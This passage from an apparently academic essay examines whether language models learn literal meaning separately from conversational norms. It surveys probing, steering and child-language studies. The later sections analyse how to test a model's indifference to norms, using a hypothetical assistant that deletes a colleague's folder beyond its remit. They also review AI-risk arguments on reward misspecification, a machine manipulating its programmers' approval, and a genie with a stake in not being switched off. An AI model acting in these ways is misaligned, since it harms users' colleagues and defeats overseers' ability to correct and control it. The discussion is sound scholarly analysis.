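Politeness scores hardly improved with more training text. The best score, 80 per cent, came from a version of GPT-2 trained on under 10 million words, while OLMo-1B, trained on vastly more, scored 67 per cent. Askari and colleagues infer that social norms do not emerge automatically from large-scale training. Another explanation is that people on the internet are often rude. A base model that predicts "I hate it" as the answer to "Do you like my dress?" may be accurately predicting what people in its training text would say,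 and it could do so while also representing the answer as unkind. A test based on probabilities measures how closely a model's predictions follow a norm, which may differ from what the model has learned about the norm.

Models do not learn literal meaning all at once either. In "She can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose", the phrase "let alone" presents roasting a goose as the more demanding task. This is part of the phrase's conventional meaning, much as signalling an inference is part of the meaning of "therefore". *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that child-scale models learned some of the grammatical restrictions on the phrase but scored 4.9 per cent on a test of its meaning, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4.1.

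Chang and Bergen likewise report that language models learn grammar fairly reliably early in training. There is therefore stronger evidence that models learn grammar before meaning than that they learn literal meaning before implied meaning. A model trained on too little text to learn "let alone" may still have learned that when someone asks about an open window, someone often closes it.

### Changing the text that a model learns from

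A more direct test would change only the pragmatic evidence in the training text. If learning literal meaning depends on learning how people choose what to say, a model trained without that evidence should learn literal meaning less well.

Experiments of this kind can use an existing method, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls filtered corpus training. Researchers train two otherwise identical models, one on a full collection of text and one on the same collection without a certain type of sentence. For example, they can remove every sentence whose subject is a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet" and then test whether the model trained on the filtered text still makes the verb agree with "keys". If it does almost as well as the other model, it has generalised from the sentences that remained.

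Researchers studying "let alone" used the same approach. In some training runs they deleted every sentence that contained the phrase, and in others they removed one or both of its words altogether. They then tested the model's grasp of the construction's grammar. These filters removed the construction and some related forms, but conversational norms still influenced the rest of the text.

No published training run on natural text seems to have removed or altered this influence, although one may have been missed. Part of it would be easy to remove. A program could delete phrases such as "some, indeed all" and "some but not all", and researchers could then test whether the model still took "some" to mean "at least one" in the school inspector's conditional. This would show how much a model depends on explicit clues.

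The rest is much harder to remove, because when a writer avoids "some" because everyone passed, no particular string in the text marks that decision. To change the pattern, researchers would have to add uninformative sentences to the text, and they would need to know the facts behind each passage to write them. Generating the whole collection with simulated speakers would be easier, as in the artificial-language experiments that tested whether entailment can be recovered from text. Researchers could then train one model on text from speakers who try to be informative, and another on text from speakers who describe the same events with any true sentence.

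### Learning words from more and less pragmatic speakers

*Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) reports the closest experiment to this, a simulated picture game in which a speaker describes one of several coloured shapes and a listener has to find it. The speaker can name the colour, the shape or both, with a penalty for each word. The listeners had to learn the words' meanings from scratch.

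The researchers used an explicit speaker, which assumed that the listener would take words literally, and a terser one, which assumed that the listener would also reason about the speaker's choices. If the pictures included a red circle and a red square, the terser speaker might pick out the circle by saying only "red", relying on the listener to think that "square" would have been the better word for the other picture. With five pictures, the explicit speaker used 1.24 words on average and the terser one used 1.09.

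The researchers also trained two kinds of listener. One treated descriptions literally while it learned, and the other had a built-in model of how speakers choose descriptions. After training, the researchers tested every listener with the explicit speaker.

| | Learned from the explicit speaker | Learned from the terse speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning listener | 84.8% | 83.2% |

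Guessing among five pictures would be right 20 per cent of the time, so even the literal listener learned most of what it needed from the terse speaker. In this game, a learner could learn word meanings without any model of the speaker. But having such a model raised accuracy by about four percentage points with either teacher, while learning from the terse speaker lowered it by about one and a half.

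The advantage seems to have arisen during learning. When the researchers gave the extra reasoning only at the test to a listener that had learned literally, its accuracy with the explicit speaker rose only from 85.5 to 85.6 per cent. That listener had learned under easier conditions, so the comparison is not exact. It still supports the use theory's weaker claim about evidence, that allowing for how people choose their words helps a learner find out what the words mean.

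The experiment cannot show that text alone would have the same effect, because the listeners saw the pictures, while a model trained on text has only the descriptions. Naszádi and her co-authors also built the reasoning into the listener, so they did not test whether a learner would develop it unaided. Finally, both speakers tried to be informative. Even the explicit speaker was Gricean and just expected less of the listener, so no listener learned from a speaker who chose at random among the true descriptions.

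### Learning together and learning jointly

Across these studies, larger models trained on more text tend to do better at both literal and implied meaning. Recent base models show that a model can learn a good deal about what people convey just by predicting text. No experiment found a model that had mastered literal meaning but performed at chance on every kind of implied meaning.

Improvement in both literal and implied meaning does not show that a model has to learn the two jointly, because more text and more parameters help a model with almost everything. Similarly, a pupil who spends another year at school will probably improve in both French and geography, even if neither subject depends on the other. To establish a dependence, researchers would have to change the evidence for one kind of meaning while holding the evidence for the other fixed.

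Training a model on ordinary text cannot show whether it could learn literal meaning without conversational norms, because the same sentences are evidence of both. Every sentence with "some" is evidence of what the word means and of when people prefer to say it. Even a model that separated the two perfectly would show only that they can be separated after learning, not that a model could have learned literal meaning from text in which nobody followed those norms.

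## Whether people and models hold the two apart

Children also learn words from speakers who follow conversational norms, and nobody could ethically raise a child among speakers who don't. But psychologists can ask whether someone can be good at understanding literal meaning and poor at working out what people convey. Researchers can also read and change the numbers inside a language model while it interprets a sentence.

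### Children who accept "some" when "all" is true

Noveck (2001) asked children aged 8 to 10 to judge sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks". That example is literally true but underinformative, because all giraffes have long necks. According to *Some Pieces Are Missing*, the children accepted such sentences 89 per cent of the time and adults only 41 per cent. Later experiments found the same pattern for other weak words. For example, five-year-olds accept "or" when "and" is true, and "start" when "finish" is true.

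These children seem to have learned the literal meaning of "some" before the implicature. GPT-2 and BERT, by contrast, leaned towards the "not all" reading in Cho and Kim's experiment, although a similarity score is hard to compare with a child's judgement. The children's answers also have a second explanation.

In *Pragmatic tolerance*, Katsos and Bishop (2011) argued that children notice underinformative sentences but don't consider them bad enough to reject. When five- and six-year-olds had to say whether a puppet's description was right or wrong, they usually accepted "some" where "all" was true. When they could instead reward the puppet with a small, medium or large strawberry, they tended to choose the medium one. A child who saw nothing wrong with the description would have given the large one.

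Yes-or-no answers therefore reflect both what listeners notice and how willing they are to object. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* reports that social context changed people's yes-or-no judgements of such sentences but not their graded ones. *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate* reports that the number of available answers affects how often people appear to draw the inference. These effects may help explain why studies disagree about the age at which children learn to draw it. *Comprehension of Generalized Conversational Implicatures by Children* describes a study which found that the ability begins to develop at four and resembles an adult's by seven, yet Noveck's older children still accepted most of his sentences.

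Averages can also hide large differences between children. In a French study, *Children's Acquisition of Homogeneity in Plural Definite Descriptions*, children rejected underinformative "some" 46 per cent of the time and adults 50 per cent. But the children fell into two groups, one that nearly always accepted it and one that nearly always rejected it.

Katsos and Bishop's reply weakens the claim that young children know only literal meaning, but it doesn't show that children draw the implicature. A child may think "some" is a poor description of a picture in which every giraffe has a long neck, but still not conclude "not all" when someone says "some" about giraffes the child can't see.

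Adults sometimes use the literal reading too. *Entertain, then Cancel* cites experiments in which adults took longer to reject "Some elephants are mammals" than to accept it, and rejected it less often when they were hurried or had to remember something else. These results suggest that inferring "not all" from "some" takes extra effort, although other experiments found no such delay.

### Autism and brain damage

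Autism provides a useful comparison, because a diagnosis requires difficulties in social communication but many autistic people have typical or better vocabulary and grammar. If the step from "some" to "not all" depended on the skills that make everyday conversation hard for them, they should take it less often. Most studies of adults find that they don't. Schaeken, Van Haeren and Bambini (2018), in *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, report that autistic adults often interpret "some" as "not all", as comparison groups do. ("Scalar" means that the words form a scale from weaker to stronger.)

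The review *Language in autism* cites four studies in which autistic participants drew these implicatures without difficulty, and at least two with contrary evidence. It also cites evidence that autistic people understand conventional requests such as "Can you pass me the salt?" The results for autistic children are less clear. Schaeken and his co-authors gave them sentences such as "Some elephants have trunks" and describe the responses as "dichotomized", or split between the extremes. This could reflect a difference in how much underinformativeness the children tolerate rather than whether they notice it.

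Damage to the right side of the brain is another standard example. Most people depend mainly on the left side for grammar and vocabulary, so after a stroke on the right, a patient may speak fluently and understand plain statements but miss jokes, sarcasm and hints. *Expressive pragmatic language in mood and psychotic disorders* lists right-hemisphere damage, along with autism and aphasia (loss of language after brain damage), among the conditions that affect pragmatic communication. These strokes can also affect attention and the recognition of emotion, which help people to understand sarcasm, so the example is weaker evidence for a separate pragmatic ability than it first appears.

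### Linguistic and social pragmatics

Autistic adults often draw scalar implicatures but have trouble with other kinds of implied meaning, so "pragmatics" may cover more than one ability. Andrés-Roqueta and Katsos (2017), in *The Contribution of Grammar, Vocabulary and Theory of Mind*, distinguish linguistic from social pragmatics. Tasks in linguistic pragmatics, such as understanding "Can you pass the salt?", require only knowledge of the language and its conventions. Social pragmatics also requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes or wants. For example, to recognise that a friend who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is joking, the listener must realise that the friend doesn't believe it.

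Inferring "not all" from "some" only sometimes requires considering what the speaker knows. Everyone knows that all giraffes have long necks, so a participant who hears "Some giraffes have long necks" doesn't need to consider the speaker's knowledge. But when a teacher says "Some of the students passed", the inference that not all of them passed depends on whether the teacher has seen every mark. An autistic adult who rejects the giraffe sentence has therefore shown sensitivity to informativeness, but not necessarily the full reasoning that Grice described.

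A word's conventional meaning can also be harder to understand than the distinction suggests. The Mandarin word "ye" means "also", and a sentence like "Mia also passed" takes for granted that someone else passed. *Comprehension of the Presupposition Trigger Ye "Also" by Mandarin-Speaking Preschoolers* reports that autistic children had difficulty with "ye", even though this assumption is part of the word's meaning. The harder task may be finding the relevant part of the context, whether or not that requires reasoning about another person's mind.

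Researchers have looked for separate abilities using factor analysis, which finds test scores that rise and fall together across people. This pattern suggests that the scores depend on something in common. In *Judging meaning*, Wilson and Bishop (2020) gave 191 autistic and non-autistic adults a set of online tests. The tests of inference and social understanding all formed a single factor, which the researchers called "receptive communication", and vocabulary was separate from it. Autistic participants scored lower on this factor but had more advanced vocabularies.

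This is good evidence that a person can know many words and still find it relatively hard to work out what people convey. It doesn't support dividing pragmatics into two, since one factor covered all the other tests. Wilson and Bishop expected a specific difficulty with theory of mind, but the data suggested broader differences in how autistic people process information when they judge communication. Vocabulary is also only part of literal meaning, since a person can define every word in "Some of the students passed" without having considered whether the sentence is true when all of them passed.

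*The Role of Social and Emotional Adjustment* cites studies in which pragmatic skill emerges as distinct from vocabulary and grammar in children by the age of six or seven. However, *Parent-Reported Communication Abilities of Children with Sotos Syndrome* compared parents' ratings of children with two genetic conditions, Sotos and Williams syndromes, and found that both groups had about as much difficulty with the structure of language as with its use. A condition that affects development broadly could reduce both skills without either depending on the other.

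### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to predict something about the text, such as whether the writer wants praise or criticism. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe predicts accurately on examples outside its training data, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two cases.

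The model may still not use this information. The probe may have detected something that only accompanies the feature of interest, such as friendlier wording in messages that ask for praise. A sufficiently powerful probe may also make an inference that the model doesn't. If the model's vectors record the word "some" and the fact that the teacher saw every mark, the probe could learn to combine them into "not all" even if the model never does. Even if the model does draw the inference, later stages of its computation may not use it.

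Researchers therefore also change the vectors to see how the model's behavior changes. In steering, they add a list of numbers to a vector to push it in a chosen direction. In patching, they replace the model's activity on one text with its activity on another. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a plan to pair each probe with a steering test. If a probe is accurate but steering rarely changes the model's answer, that would count as evidence that the probe had found an accidental feature of the data. However, the model might still use the information in a form or at a stage that the steering did not reach.

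Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found such a mismatch. In one example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, overlooking the need to bring the car. The researchers compared such questions with versions in which the hidden requirement no longer applied. Probes distinguished the two versions with 94.5 per cent accuracy in the open model Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, also open.

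They then took each model's activity on a question that stated the requirement explicitly and patched it into the original question, at the layer where the probe worked best. In Qwen3-14B, the average effect was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, patching left the odds almost unchanged, even though probes had worked well on both models.

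According to the researchers, the models failed to pass information on to the decision. They checked that the patch had little effect when the requirement did not apply, but in Qwen3-14B it still changed the odds by a factor of about two. They did not test literal comprehension, and much of what the models missed was a fact about car washes rather than a norm of conversation.

### Models that represent what a person wants

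Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a case closer to ordinary conversation. Someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of the message end with the same words and differ only in the sentence before them. In one, the writer says she is proud of the birdhouse, and in the other, the writer says he would rather hear its flaws now.

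Probes distinguished the two intentions perfectly in six models, even on phrasings absent from their training data, while a classifier that used only the words performed at chance. Two base models gave nearly the same result, so this information can be present without post-training. In a harder version, the writer never stated a preference, and the model had to infer it from a remark that the object was a birthday present or would go in a portfolio. The probes were then 87 to 95 per cent accurate, but the classifier that used only the words also did better, reaching 65 per cent.

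Three of the six models often failed to act on the intention. Qwen2.5-3B avoided unwanted feedback for only 65 per cent of the people who wanted recognition, and steering raised this to 98 per cent. Three human raters, including Kwon, judged a smaller sample and found a similar improvement.

Steering the model with the difference between the average vectors for the two intentions, taken at the layer where the probe worked best, did not produce the desired behaviour, but steering with a different direction at a later layer did. A vector that can be used to detect an intention therefore does not necessarily control the reply.

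Kwon checked that the steered replies remained coherent but did not test whether the model still understood literal meaning. The steering could also override an explicit request, so someone who asked for criticism might not get it. That side effect makes it hard to call the change purely pragmatic.

### When more thinking removes an implicature

*Entertain, then Cancel* varied how long models reasoned in writing before they answered, without altering the models. It covers 40 open and seven closed models. In 30 of the open models, more reasoning reduced at least one of two readings, "some" as "not all" and "or" as "not both". Four showed the opposite effect.

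The researchers also made Qwen3-8B answer partway through its reasoning. It gave the "not all" reading 35.8 per cent of the time with no reasoning, 52 per cent after 128 tokens, and 1.1 per cent by the end. If implicatures simply required effort, as some experiments on adults suggest, more reasoning should have produced more of them.

The same model got better at other kinds of implied meaning when it reasoned for longer, improving by 17.5 percentage points on one collection of indirect answers and 10.7 points on figurative language. So a single model can get worse at one kind of pragmatic inference while getting better at another. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in autistic adults, who tend to keep scalar implicatures and have more trouble where context matters. But the model's literal answer need not be an error, since both readings of "some" are permissible and a model that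 reasons at length may treat the question as an exercise in logic.

The researchers tried to restore the implicature by taking the model's answer after 128 tokens, but only for questions about what a speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes. On questions about whether such a sentence was an adequate description, accuracy rose from 1.2 to 20.5 per cent. Accuracy on literal questions stayed the same because the method did not apply to them. The researchers say their results do not identify a mechanism inside the model.

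### Steering, knocking out and tracing

Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, asked whether models encode differences in how readily people draw inferences from scalar words. People readily infer "not all" from "some", for example, but seldom infer "not hot" from "warm". Four models processed three sentences for each of 121 word pairs, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the versions with "all" and "not all". Cho then steered the models by moving their representation of the "some" sentence away from "all" and towards "not all".

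Unsurprisingly, it was often closer to "not all" after this change. Pushing every pair equally hard erased the earlier differences between words, but pushing harder on pairs for which people draw the inference more readily preserved some of them. Cho only compared altered copies of the representations with one another. The models never used those copies to answer anything, so the experiment could not reveal any effect on behaviour or literal comprehension.

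The clearest evidence of a selective effect comes from idioms. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, used 245 idioms that can also be taken literally. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", a continuation like "old" indicates the figurative reading and "angry" the literal one. The researchers disabled parts of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by replacing their activity on the idiom with an average.

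Disabling parts of the first four layers made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. In the most affected attention layer (attention combines information from different words), the total probability of the figurative words fell by 0.30 and that of the literal words rose by 0.16. Literal paraphrases such as "He would kick the container" were generally disrupted less, although disabling one component of the first layer disrupted every kind of sentence. Results were similar in three other models.

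The model therefore lost much of the figurative reading and kept the literal one. However, "kick the bucket" means "die" by convention, and a listener could not work that out by reasoning about the speaker's purposes. Oh and colleagues separated two meanings that the phrase already has, which is closer to separating the two senses of "bank" than to removing an implicature. They also measured which words the model considered likely to come next, not its answers to questions about what the sentences meant.

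Another approach is to compare the circuits a model uses for different tasks, where a circuit is a set of parts that is enough to perform a task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used this approach to test an idea from neuroscience. On one influential but disputed account, the brain's network for grammar and word meaning is separate from its regions for theory of mind. The researchers found circuits in five base models for ten tasks. Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement, and half tested abilities such as tracking objects or recalling facts.

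The circuits overlapped little, whether or not they came from the same half. But a circuit for one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on the remaining tasks, which is some evidence of a partial division. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning, the category that includes pragmatics, because the models were generally poor at it. They therefore didn't test whether the circuits for literal meaning and implicature are separate.

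### What a clean dissociation would look like

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another shows the reverse. Researchers could look for one in a language model by making two different changes to it and asking it the same questions after each change.

| Question | Implicature lost, literal meaning kept | Literal meaning lost, implicature kept |
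|---|---|---|
| Everyone passed. Is "Some of the students passed" true? | Yes | At chance |
| Does "Three of the students passed" entail "Some of the students passed"? | Yes | At chance |
| A teacher who has seen every mark says "Some of the students passed". Did some fail? | Can't tell | Probably |
| "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." Is that a yes or a no? | Can't tell | No |

The first pattern alone could arise because implicatures are harder than entailments. Any damage to the model might then affect implicatures first, just as a tired person makes mistakes in long division before addition. Neuropsychologists look for the second pattern partly to rule out this explanation.

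For implicature, however, the second pattern may be impossible if Grice is right that listeners work out "not all" from the literal meaning of "some". A model that had lost that meaning could still answer correctly if it had learned "not all" directly as a habit. The small models' preference for that reading suggests this might happen. The second pattern would therefore be evidence that a model reaches "not all" without using the literal meaning, and its absence would not be evidence against a separation between literal meaning and norms of use. A better control would be an unrelated task as hard as the implicature questions. If the change removed implicatures but left both entailment and this task intact, difficulty could not explain the result.

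No published experiment seems to have shown either pattern for conversational implicature in a language model. Most of the intervention studies did not test literal comprehension. Adding such a test would be easy: after steering a model away from "not all", researchers could ask it whether the school in the inspector's conditional keeps its licence when every student passes.

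## What indifference to norms would require

Even a clean separation between literal meaning and implicature would show only what a model knows. Whether the model is indifferent to norms depends on how this knowledge affects its behaviour. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "delete the old files" on a shared computer, and the assistant deletes a colleague's folder. Three quite different explanations could account for the same loss.

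The assistant was indifferent to the norm only if it knew that the folder was off limits and this knowledge had no influence on its choice. It may instead not have known that the norm applied, either because it had never learned that people on a shared computer leave one another's work alone or because it didn't realise whose folder it was. Or it may have known the norm and given it some weight, but less than it gave to another aim, such as freeing enough space for an urgent backup.

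Indifference to a norm also differs from hostility to it. An assistant that looked for the colleague's folder because deleting it was forbidden would still be guided by the norm, though towards breaking it.

### Evidence of indifference

A single deletion is not enough to distinguish these explanations. To show that a model is indifferent to a norm, an experimenter needs evidence that the model identifies the norm in that situation, that it acts against the norm, and that neither confusion nor a competing instruction explains the action.

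General knowledge of a norm is not enough to show that a model is indifferent to it, because the model may not notice that the norm applies to the case at hand. The models that recommended walking to the car wash knew that washing a car requires the car. Asking about the norm just before the model acts could remind it of the norm and change the result, while asking afterwards might show only what it recognizes in hindsight. Psychologists cannot avoid this problem with people, but an experimenter can run two copies of a model from the same point, asking one whose folder it is and whether the assistant may delete it, and letting the other act.

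Reminding the model of the norm is still useful as a separate test, because a model that then spares the folder had probably overlooked the norm. Competing instructions are harder to rule out as the reason for a deletion. A user who says "clear all the space you can and don't ask questions" has given the model a reason to delete the folder, and so has a user who asks it to play a saboteur in a story. A model that obeys may give some weight to the colleague's work but more to following instructions.

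It is also hard to tell a small weight from none. Suppose breaking the norm saves g minutes of work, and the model breaks it whenever g exceeds w, the weight it gives the norm. If w is 10, the model will delete the folder to save half an hour but not to save five minutes. An experimenter who tests only the half-hour case will get the same result as if w were zero. Testing smaller savings narrows the range of possible weights, but the most direct test of zero is a choice in which the model has nothing to gain. For example, it could choose between deleting two folders of the same size, one with the colleague's work and the other with the user's discarded downloads. A model with any weight above zero would always delete the downloads, while a model with no weight would delete the colleague's folder about half the time, as long as the experimenter varied details such as which folder came first.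 The chance that a model with no weight would spare the colleague's folder 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

| The model's condition | Can it say what the norm requires here? | What does it do with nothing to gain? | Does a reminder help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know the norm | No | Breaks the norm about half the time | Yes, if it would care |
| Another aim outweighs the norm | Yes | Keeps the norm | Very little |
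| It is indifferent to the norm | Yes | Breaks the norm about half the time | No |

Real models are less consistent than this simple rule, so an experimenter would compare frequencies rather than look for perfect patterns.

A model that is indifferent to truthfulness might say anything when asked what truthfulness requires, so its answer might not show whether it knows the norm. Similarly, a speaker who was indifferent to every semantic norm would use "tiger" for teapots as readily as for tigers, and nobody could learn from her words that she knew the difference. A speaker can therefore show that she knows a norm and is indifferent to it only if she follows some others. One solution is to set a task in which the correct answer helps the model, such as finding the false statements in somebody else's report.

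### Liars and bullshitters

Suppose a teacher knows that every student passed but frightens the parents by telling them "None of the students passed". She breaks the norm of truthfulness but also depends on it. The parents believe her because teachers normally tell the truth about results. She must also keep track of the truth to avoid telling it.

Some liars give truthfulness considerable weight, such as a teacher who regrets having to lie to protect a pupil from a violent parent. A swindler gives it none, in that he never counts a statement's falsity as a reason not to make it. But he is not indifferent to the norm, because his knowledge of it guides nearly everything he says. He uses it to work out what people will believe and when they will become suspicious. With nothing to gain, he might behave just like an indifferent speaker. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing what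 the audience expects, because only the swindler would adjust his story.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars from bullshitters. According to a review in Philosophy Now, he thought that both try to get away with something, but that the bullshitter has no concern for the truth and may happen to say something true. For example, a teacher who has not looked at the marks may tell the school inspector that nearly everyone passed, because she wants the meeting to end. She would have said the same if nearly everyone had failed. An honest teacher's answer would depend on the results, and so would a lying teacher's, though in a different way. An experimenter can therefore test a model for bullshit by changing the evidence available to it, asking the same question again, and seeing whether the answer changes.

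A person can be indifferent to truth and still want something. Frankfurt says in *On Bullshit* that when bullshit is pretentious, pretentiousness is the motive for it and not part of what makes it bullshit. A teacher might bullshit an inspector to get out of a meeting. She doesn't care whether her statement is true, but she probably does care that the inspector expects teachers to be truthful, because if he didn't, he would keep asking questions. So she is not completely indifferent to the norm of truthfulness.

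Some bullshitters care about saying only true things. A student who cannot answer an exam question may fill a page with remarks on related subjects, taking care that each is true. He follows the norm of truthfulness but neglects relevance. Showing that a model is indifferent to one norm therefore does not show that it is indifferent to the others.

### The amoralist

Moral philosophers have discussed a purer case, the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone apparently rational and strong-willed who seems to make moral judgements "while remaining utterly indifferent". An amoralist might agree that it is wrong to destroy the only copy of a colleague's work, explain why, and feel no reluctance to do it. This indifference doesn't come from a competing temptation or from being so depressed that nothing matters.

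Philosophers disagree about whether an amoralist is possible. As *Motivação moral* (2022) explains, motivational internalists hold that a moral judgement implies a motivation to act accordingly. Externalists deny this and accept that there could be amoralists. An internalist can reply that the amoralist does not fully understand moral words, or at least does not use them to make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that she uses "wrong" as if it were in inverted commas, to mean "what people call wrong". On this reading, she knows a great deal about other people's morality but has no moral opinions of her own.

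The externalist can point out that the amoralist applies "wrong" to the same actions as everyone else, including actions nobody has discussed before. Michael Smith, an internalist, thought this was not enough. He compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who uses a machine to name the colours of objects correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether the blind person has fully mastered colour words, so correct use alone does not show that the amoralist has mastered moral ones.

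Smith also argued that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. If a friend convinces them that they should vote for a different party, they will normally want to vote for it. An internalist can explain this directly, whereas an externalist seems to have to assume that good people have a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith thought that good people care about things like their friends' welfare, and not only about rightness. The externalist can answer that many people care about both, and that it is fine to want to do the right thing before knowing what it is.

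This dispute matters less for language models than it may seem to, because neither side's account allows a user to infer good conduct from accurate answers. Suppose a model sorts actions into right and wrong as accurately as a careful person but then deletes the folder. An externalist would say that it understands what is wrong and doesn't care, while an internalist would say that it only knows what people call wrong. Internalists think that genuine moral judgements motivate, but they cannot assume that a model's answers express such judgements, since by their own account the amoralist can give the same answers.

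Being indifferent to the norm also doesn't exempt someone from it. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* distinguishes the claim that moral judgements motivate from the claim that a moral obligation entails a reason to act. A person could have a good reason to leave the folder alone, and even say that she does, without being at all motivated to leave it alone.

The internalist reply is about moral judgements, so it gives no reason to think that anyone who knows that "some" suggests "not all" must want to be informative, or that the codebreaker must want to be honest with the enemy.

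### The literal-minded machine

Writers on the dangers of AI have long used stories about machines that grant wishes too literally. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", which makes whatever future its user describes very likely. If a man trying to rescue his mother from a burning building asked for her to be far from its centre, the device could grant the wish by throwing her out. He could add a button to press if he regretted the result, and make the device avoid any future in which he presses it, but a burning beam might kill him before he reached the button. The Outcome Pump does not understand what anybody wants, so it is an example of ignorance rather than indifference.

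In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) objects to similar stories about machines that are supposed to be extremely intelligent. In one, programmers tell a machine to maximise human happiness, and it decides to keep everyone on a drug that produces pleasure. Loosemore argues that a machine intelligent enough to overcome all human resistance would understand that the programmers did not mean this. It would also know that its own reasoning could go wrong, because abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, probability estimates contain errors, and a limited machine must stop searching before it has considered everything. When the programmers protested, it would recognise their protest as evidence of such an error. Loosemore says the story works only if the machine answers "I don't care".

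He thinks that people find this answer plausible because they imagine a machine that reasons from explicit goal statements and never reconsiders a conclusion. He contrasts this machine with systems in which many weak constraints influence one another, so that context shapes both what the system believes and what it tries to do. He observed that the roughly seven billion people then alive were all systems of the second kind, and that nobody had built a machine of the first kind with general human abilities.

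The best-known answer to this argument is Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger accepts that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what its programmers meant, perhaps better than they did. But he argues that they have to write its goals before it is intelligent enough to help them, and that its later understanding will not replace those goals unless they have already given it a reason to replace them. Adding "when you understand what we meant, do that" would not solve the problem, because the programmers would have to write this instruction in code too, and could make a mistake in it.

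*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a post from 2023, explains that the genie in Bensinger's title pursues the goal in its code exactly but doesn't care what the programmers intended. The title is commonly misunderstood to mean that the genie disregards the goal in its code.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, simplified here, makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose programmers want a machine to make people happy, but its goal code counts the smiling faces that a camera detects. Ten happy people score 10, and a trillion microscopic drawings of smiling faces score a trillion. The programmers say they didn't mean drawings. If the machine's goal is to do what they meant, their protest is evidence that it has misunderstood the goal. If its goal is to get the highest count, the protest is true but doesn't change either score. Knowing that it can make mistakes might lead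 the machine to check its arithmetic, but not to count something else.

Loosemore suggests adding code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had warned that a machine instructed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why it would do this if it was supposed to check with them first. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. The machine could rewire them if its instruction was to maximise their approval, but not if it had to do nothing until they had agreed, with their minds unaltered.

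Bensinger's answer therefore rebuts the charge that the indifferent machine is incoherent, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build one. It also relies on a design in which the machine's goal is separate from its understanding of language, and Loosemore was right to ask whether other designs would behave the same way. The genie also isn't completely indifferent, because if its programmers could switch it off, it would, like the swindler, have a use for its knowledge of what they wanted.

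### Instructions given in ordinary language

A language model interprets the instruction "delete the old files" using what it learned by predicting how people use words, and it has no separate piece of code that defines "old files". If the model has learned that people who say this rarely mean a colleague's files, that knowledge is available from the start. Models sometimes interpret people too literally, as with the exaggerated price of a kettle, but that result showed a failure to combine what they knew, not a separate literal goal.

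The 2023 post distinguishes between understanding human values, stating them in a form that people can inspect and use, and caring about them. It argues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released that year, had made the second much easier, but it does not claim that the model cared about human values. The reason it gives is that GPT-4 generally did what users intended and could judge whether an outcome was good about as well as an ordinary person.

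In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4 might only understand or predict human morality. He thinks this is possible but less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behaviour learned in training generalises to new situations. That explanation is a reasonable starting assumption, but ordinary good behaviour is limited evidence for it. Developers reward the assistant in post-training for acting as people want, so obeying the norm usually also earns the reward. A better test would use situations in which obeying the norm does not earn the reward.

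Post-training can also reintroduce a measure like the count of smiling faces. If developers rewarded a model for the amount of disk space it frees, the model would still understand "old" as well as before, but the reward would not depend on whether it used this understanding. The knowledge a model uses to interpret an instruction makes the model less likely to misunderstand, but something else has to make it act on what it understood.

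In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2022) argues that two agents cannot reliably align their values in complex situations without linguistic communication. He compares this to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person (the principal) asks another (the agent) to act for him. In one example, a customer orders groceries online and wants fresh food, but the grocer wants to get rid of food that is about to expire, and the customer cannot see what the grocer does. LaCroix concludes that such problems are mainly about unequal information, that solving them requires transferring information, and that only language can transfer enough in complex cases. This is partly because language is compositional, so people can combine words into new and precise instructions such as "delete the old files, except the ones my colleague made".

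LaCroix claims only that language is necessary for alignment, so a genie that understands every word but doesn't care is no counterexample. But such a genie does cast doubt on his premise that alignment is mainly a problem of information. LaCroix cites the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, who argue that a fully informed principal could write a contract that controlled the agent even if their aims conflicted. But a contract works by offering or threatening something that matters to the agent, so it would have no effect on an agent indifferent to all its terms.

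### Predicting honest and dishonest speakers

A base model is a special case because its training gives it no instruction to be honest or helpful. It learns from honest people, liars and bullshitters alike, and from novelists who write dialogue for all of them. To predict the next word well, it has to estimate who is speaking:

probability of a word = sum over kinds of speaker of [probability of that kind of speaker, given the text so far × probability that such a speaker would use the word]

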